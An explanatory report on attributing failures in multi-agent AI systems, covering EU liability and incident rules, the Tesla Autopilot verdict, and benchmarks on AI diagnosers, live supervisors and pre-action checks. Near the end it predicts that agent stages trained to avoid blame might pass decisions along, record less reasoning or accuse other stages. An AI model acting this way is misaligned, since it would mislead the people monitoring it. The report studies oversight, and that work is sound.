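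Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. An amendment from July 2026 added fines for breaking this rule. The agreement could specify which units each component uses and who may inspect its logs after an accident.

High-risk systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks, and providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The general rule does not require a record of every input to every stage, so investigators could be unable to tell a planning fault from an execution fault even if the system complied. The Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so a company that keeps its logs only for the minimum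 six months may have deleted them before the person sues.

Providers must report serious incidents, including deaths, serious injuries and serious damage to property, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test, which a malfunction passes if the harm would certainly or probably have been avoided without it. The harm can also be indirect, as when a wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

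If the medication assistant is one AI system, the test applies to the whole assistant, so it doesn't matter that two stages each disabled the dose check. If the planner and executor are separate AI systems from different providers, each provider could argue that the overdose would have happened anyway because of the other's error. Applied strictly, the test could let both providers avoid reporting the overdose.

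Providers must investigate serious incidents, but they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. Under the draft guidance, updating the software or overwriting logs could count as such an alteration, so testing repairs on a copy is safer.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers logging and the supply-chain rules. The regulation does not mention the reporting duty, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules defining a high-risk system are also postponed, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet. Systems already on the market when the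 rules take effect are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

If the medication assistant is a medical device, the AI Act limits its incident reports to violations of fundamental rights, and its maker would normally report an overdose under medical device law instead.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive compensates people for injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover money lost because an agent made a bad payment, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. It also wouldn't have covered the deletion of Jason Lemkin's company database. Such claims depend on contracts or national law, and the claimant often has to prove that someone was at fault.

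The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to connect fault with harm. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, a court could have presumed the causal link between them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act imposes duties and fines, but a customer who loses money still needs another legal basis for compensation. Evidence about the faulty stage matters more for these claims than in product liability, because it may be the only way to connect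 a company's carelessness with the loss.

### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. While he was bent down looking for a dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

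According to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility in August 2025, which leaves 67% for the driver. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million (Gadget Review, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*), which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

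| | Driver | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 67% | 33% |
| Share of compensatory damages | about $86 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | None | $200 million |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own percentage, so Tesla did not have to cover the driver's share. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims full compensation, because a third party's carelessness does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to them. The manufacturer would then have to try to recover part of the money from the driver.

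The jury set the percentages by comparing how far each side had fallen short, not by measuring causation. If the driver's inattention and a defect in the car were both necessary for the crash, the Shapley value would give each half. The car's data could help establish its speed, what its software detected and what the driver did with the pedals. But the case also concerned what Tesla had led drivers to expect. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the pre-trial opinion discussed a 2016 Tesla video with the caption that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". An analysis of the car's perception, planning and control would not have included that video.

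Tesla argues that the car had no defect and that the driver alone was to blame. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

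The business-backed Washington Legal Foundation's brief supporting Tesla, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That conclusion doesn't follow from the jury's division of responsibility alone, because a company can bear the smaller share and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. Whether Tesla did is for the court to decide.

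The percentages could still affect the punitive damages. Electrek reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the "net compensatory damages". That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's $42.6 million share, or about $387 million if based on the full $129 million. The $200 million punitive award could stand under the higher limit.

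## What attribution can do for oversight

Knowing which stage failed improves oversight only if it helps someone prevent the next failure. *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark that Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis released in October 2026, tests this with language models in two roles. Diagnosers read a failed run and try to repair it, while live supervisors watch a run in progress and can step in once.

### Repairing a failed run with one action

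The runs take place in a simulated online shop, where an agent handles late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated refund policy or two customers with the same name. A program compares the shop's final records with the correct ones, down to the cent.

The diagnoser reads the whole run and learns that it failed, but not why. It chooses one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent finish the task, five times over. As a placebo, it also restores the same state five times and repeats the agent's original action. The score, in percentage points, is

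success rate after the replacement − success rate after the placebo

The placebo matters because agents often recover by luck. When the researchers restarted runs from random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The software also deletes or shortens free text in the replacement, so the diagnoser cannot just tell the agent what to do.

Canale and Soulis had 13 models diagnose 62 failures, averaging 66 steps, that the agents tended to repeat on new attempts. Gains ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model to use. The ranking also depends on settings. With more computation for reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained another 15.2 points, which moved it to fourth place.

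There were five failures that no model could repair. A single correction did little when several things had gone wrong. The average gain was 13.4 points in the 13 runs whose final records contained at least three kinds of error, compared with 73.5 points in the 12 runs where the agent had only missed a refund and failed to send a proper email.

Scoring by results also avoids some of the problems with labels. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step to change but ranked eighth at repairing the runs. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol always choose the last step, its gain fell from 45.2 points to 28.1.

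### A refund that was already right

In one 44-step run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds and then sent an email. The checking program found only the email wrong.

| Diagnosers | Step | Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after placebo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
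| Two models | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The refund at step 42 had been correct, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's change overpaid the customer, and the agent could not take the money back. Yet the step Gemini 3.8 Flash named in its diagnosis was only one away from the step named in the most successful diagnosis. AgenTracer's training reward gives partial credit for near misses and would have given it 61% of the credit for the step.

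Corrections at steps 34 and 43 both helped, so a successful correction does not show where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment would fix the refund.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Five models also acted as live supervisors on 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or declaration that the task was complete, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action. It could replace only one action per run, and it did not know how the run would end.

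| Supervisor | Gain as diagnoser | Gain as live supervisor | Stepped in on failing runs | Stepped in on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

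Both gains are for the 62 failing runs. GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse live than after the event, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The other three models that took both roles showed no significant gap, although the test was too small to rule out a moderate one.

GPT-6.1 Sol detected the trouble, since it intervened in every failing run. But 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy, instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also often intervened before the step it later identified when acting as a diagnoser. After such interventions, the agent still had to make the crucial decision and could repeat its mistake.

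A company therefore shouldn't choose a live supervisor by how well it explains past failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, prevented significantly more failures than GPT-6.1 Sol. It also produced about 8,700 tokens per decision, compared with 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and a run required about 17 decisions.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where fewer runs fail than the 71% in this test. If 20 of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, a supervisor that performed like Gemini 3.8 Flash would step in on about 19 of them and on 78 successful runs. Unnecessary interventions did almost no harm in the simulated shop, but a person who had to review every intervention would see about four false alarms for each real problem.

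The agents in this experiment made mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. All were small models working in one simulated office, and a single model produced 41 of the 62 failures. A stronger agent made too few repeatable mistakes to study. The supervisors were also models, so the results do not show whether a diagnosis helps a person supervise.

### Giving each check a specific duty

TraceElephant attributes a missed error to a verifier only if the verifier was explicitly responsible for catching it. Developers can assign that responsibility before anything goes wrong by deciding which errors each stage must catch and what evidence it must use.

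Failed runs often contain the evidence needed to catch the error in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failures, most of them from Who&When. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still approved the result.

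"The verifier failed" is too vague a diagnosis to guide a repair. Wang and colleagues found 44 runs in which a check wrongly approved something. The original errors were 16 bad decisions, 16 invented facts, 6 garbled handovers between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. The verifier has to look for a fact's source to catch an invented one, and read the user's original request to catch a garbled handover.

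According to the model's annotations, an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs, and fixing the task's terms at the start could have done so in 67%. Nobody has tested these estimates by adding the controls and rerunning the agents, or systematically checked the annotations.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) provides more direct evidence for specific duties. One program recalculated each run's stated total from the results the agent had received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. On 120 new runs, the two checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 successful runs. These checks work well for tasks with a calculable answer, but they would miss a plausible wrong number returned by a tool.

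Developers should also be wary of letting agents write their own checks when the agents don't know what the checks are for. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents improved programs that adjust a service's computing capacity. Over three generations, the checks they wrote missed 95%, 79% and 64% of the programs' failures. When the coding agent Codex knew what its checks were for, they caught all the failures in the comparison.

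### Checking before an irreversible action

An early mistake can limit every later correction. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the harm from an irreversible action therefore includes everything that follows from it. The €12.26 refund is a small example, because three of five continuations succeeded with the original payment and none did after the overpayment.

The best place for a check is just before such an action. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studied shell commands and code edits that do the wrong thing without producing an error message. Simple programs can catch many of these in milliseconds or less by comparing the action with the content it would change. If a wrong action goes unnoticed, later tests, reviews and repairs do not fully make up for it.

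People cannot approve every step, so Huo and colleagues advise organizations to sort an agent's decisions into those people must review beforehand, those they can review afterwards and those the agent may make alone. The medication assistant could look up a record on its own, for example, but would need a pharmacist's approval for an unusually large order. The pharmacist also needs enough time and information to refuse the order. Otherwise, they become another moral crumple zone, blamed for harm they had little power to prevent.

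### Keeping evidence that can correct a diagnosis

TraceElephant showed that judges do worse without the agents' inputs. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) found that reports the stages write about themselves are a poor substitute. It simulated a supply chain of six stages in which a defect entered at one stage, each stage filed a report that could include a suspected source, and an auditor model had to name the actual source.

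In 59.5% of the cases run with GPT-4.1 Mini, no stage had named the true source. In those cases, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time from the reports, but 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Deleting just the suspected-source line from the reports raised the auditor's accuracy to 45.2%.

Deleting the stages' suspicions lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% when a stage had named the true source. With these figures, removing the suspicions improves overall accuracy if they are wrong more than about 26% of the time. In a second simulation, of software development, removing them helped even more when they were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right. Developers can keep both observations and conclusions by storing them separately and having the auditor read the observations first.

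The auditor was also better at repeating alarms than at questioning them. It blamed no stage in 7,996 cases with no defect and no alarm. But when a GPT-4.1 Mini stage raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed a stage that was not at fault 34.4% of the time.

Saved states make replay possible and can also help a system recover, but restoring a state is often not enough. Wang and colleagues estimate that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures. In 56 others, the problem was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have run into it again.

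Dubey measured how much a diagnosis helps an agent recover from failed runs. When the software returned failed runs to an earlier step and tried again, 16% recovered. When it also told the agent which check had failed, 45% recovered. Asking for a general recheck recovered 36%, so much of the benefit may have come from prompting the agent to look again. The test had only 55 failed runs, but it suggests that a diagnosis can be useful without supplying the right answer.

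### Choosing which runs people should review

An attribution can help a reviewer decide where to look even when it is too uncertain to settle responsibility. In *ReplayRCA*, when a model chose the step that most other models had chosen, the average gain was 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for other choices. This is some evidence that a diagnosis is useful when models agree on it, and a reason to ask a person when they don't.

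The same model can give different answers when it diagnoses the same failure twice. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed 62 failures twice and chose the same step for 74% of them. Its average gain barely changed between runs, but the gain for an individual failure differed by 21 points on average. A company could use such a model to find common weaknesses while treating each diagnosis as provisional.

Reviewers have to find failures before they can diagnose them. *CatchBench* tested methods that rank unfinished runs by their risk of failing. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failing run above a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The methods scored 0.53 to 0.82 on coding tasks and 0.54 to 0.65 on customer service.

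As a rough guide, suppose failures are rare and the risk scores of failing and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width. Reviewers who examined the riskiest tenth of runs would then find about half of the failures with a ranking that scores 0.82, and just under a quarter with one that scores 0.65. Random selection would find a tenth. Even the weaker ranking finds more failures for the same reviewing time, but it would still miss most of them. Reviewers should therefore also examine some runs at random to learn about failures that the ranking overlooks.

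A good ranking achieves little if the reviewer is unreliable. In a simulation, Dubey had a lightweight monitor send only suspicious steps to a judge model. With a judge assumed to catch 90% of problems, this system retained 82% of the detections using 8% of the calls needed to judge every step. A real judge caught only 55% of problems, and at that rate the system retained 43% of the detections.

### Repairing the blamed stage and leaving the weak check

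The stage that investigators blame is not always the best one to repair. In the medication case, investigators who apply Who&When's rule blame the interpreter. The table compares two repairs, using the same error rates as before: 1% for the interpreter, 0.1% for the planner and 10% for the executor.

| Repair | Overdoses per million prescriptions |
|---|---|
| None | About 1,010 |
| Halve the interpreter's misreadings | About 505 |
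| Stop the executor fetching wrong weights | 10 |

Correcting the record lookup prevents far more harm than halving the misreadings, even though the wrong weight was not a but-for cause of the original overdose. Halving the misreadings would halve the number of overdoses, but the dose check would still fail about one time in ten.

Wang and colleagues found a similar hidden weakness in Who&When. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and crashed the system. In 25 of those runs, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. That agent may have made a real mistake, but correcting it would not stop the software from printing a made-up answer after a crash.

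After a repair, developers should therefore put the original error back to see whether the later checks catch it. In the hospital's case, they would feed the repaired assistant a prescription misread as 5 mg and confirm that it blocks the order.

### Rewarding stages for avoiding blame

Developers may also want to use attribution to train the stages. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes finding the first error in a failed run, pairing the harmful message with a better one, and training the agent to prefer the better message. The method would also credit later messages that help the system recover.

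The quality of this training depends on accurate diagnoses. On long traces, the best method in LongRCA Bench identified the labelled step in fewer than a third of runs. Many training pairs could therefore correct a message that did not cause the failure. An agent might learn to avoid actions that look suspicious in a trace, whether or not they cause failures.

Even accurate blame can reward the wrong behaviour, as when the Shapley value favoured a useless dose check over a spot check that sometimes worked. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed an alternative rule that leaves some of the harm unassigned, but they warn that blaming agents too little can also have bad effects because it leaves poor behaviour unpenalised.

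A stage trained to avoid blame might pass difficult decisions to another stage, send every case to a person or record less of its reasoning. It might also accuse other stages, which could work well against an auditor like Arslan's. These are predictions from the incentives, and there appears to be no published experiment that tests them by training stages to avoid blame.

The closest experiments did not reward agents for avoiding blame. Arslan tested whether agents protect their own company. With six companies in the chain, GPT-4.1 Mini agents correctly named the source of a defect 6.1% of the time when it was their own company and 37.2% of the time when it was another. The defect's position in the chain explained this difference, rather than self-protection. Accuracy varied with position in much the same way when one company ran every stage.

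*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) asked agents working in pairs how much credit they deserved for a success and how much blame for a failure. The agents favoured themselves less than people did. The study does not show how agents would behave after training that penalised them for being blamed.

Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to reward the stages for the whole system's results and use blame only to decide what to inspect. Developers who train on blame should measure harm separately. If a stage's blame falls while the system does as much harm as before, the stage may only have learned to avoid blame.
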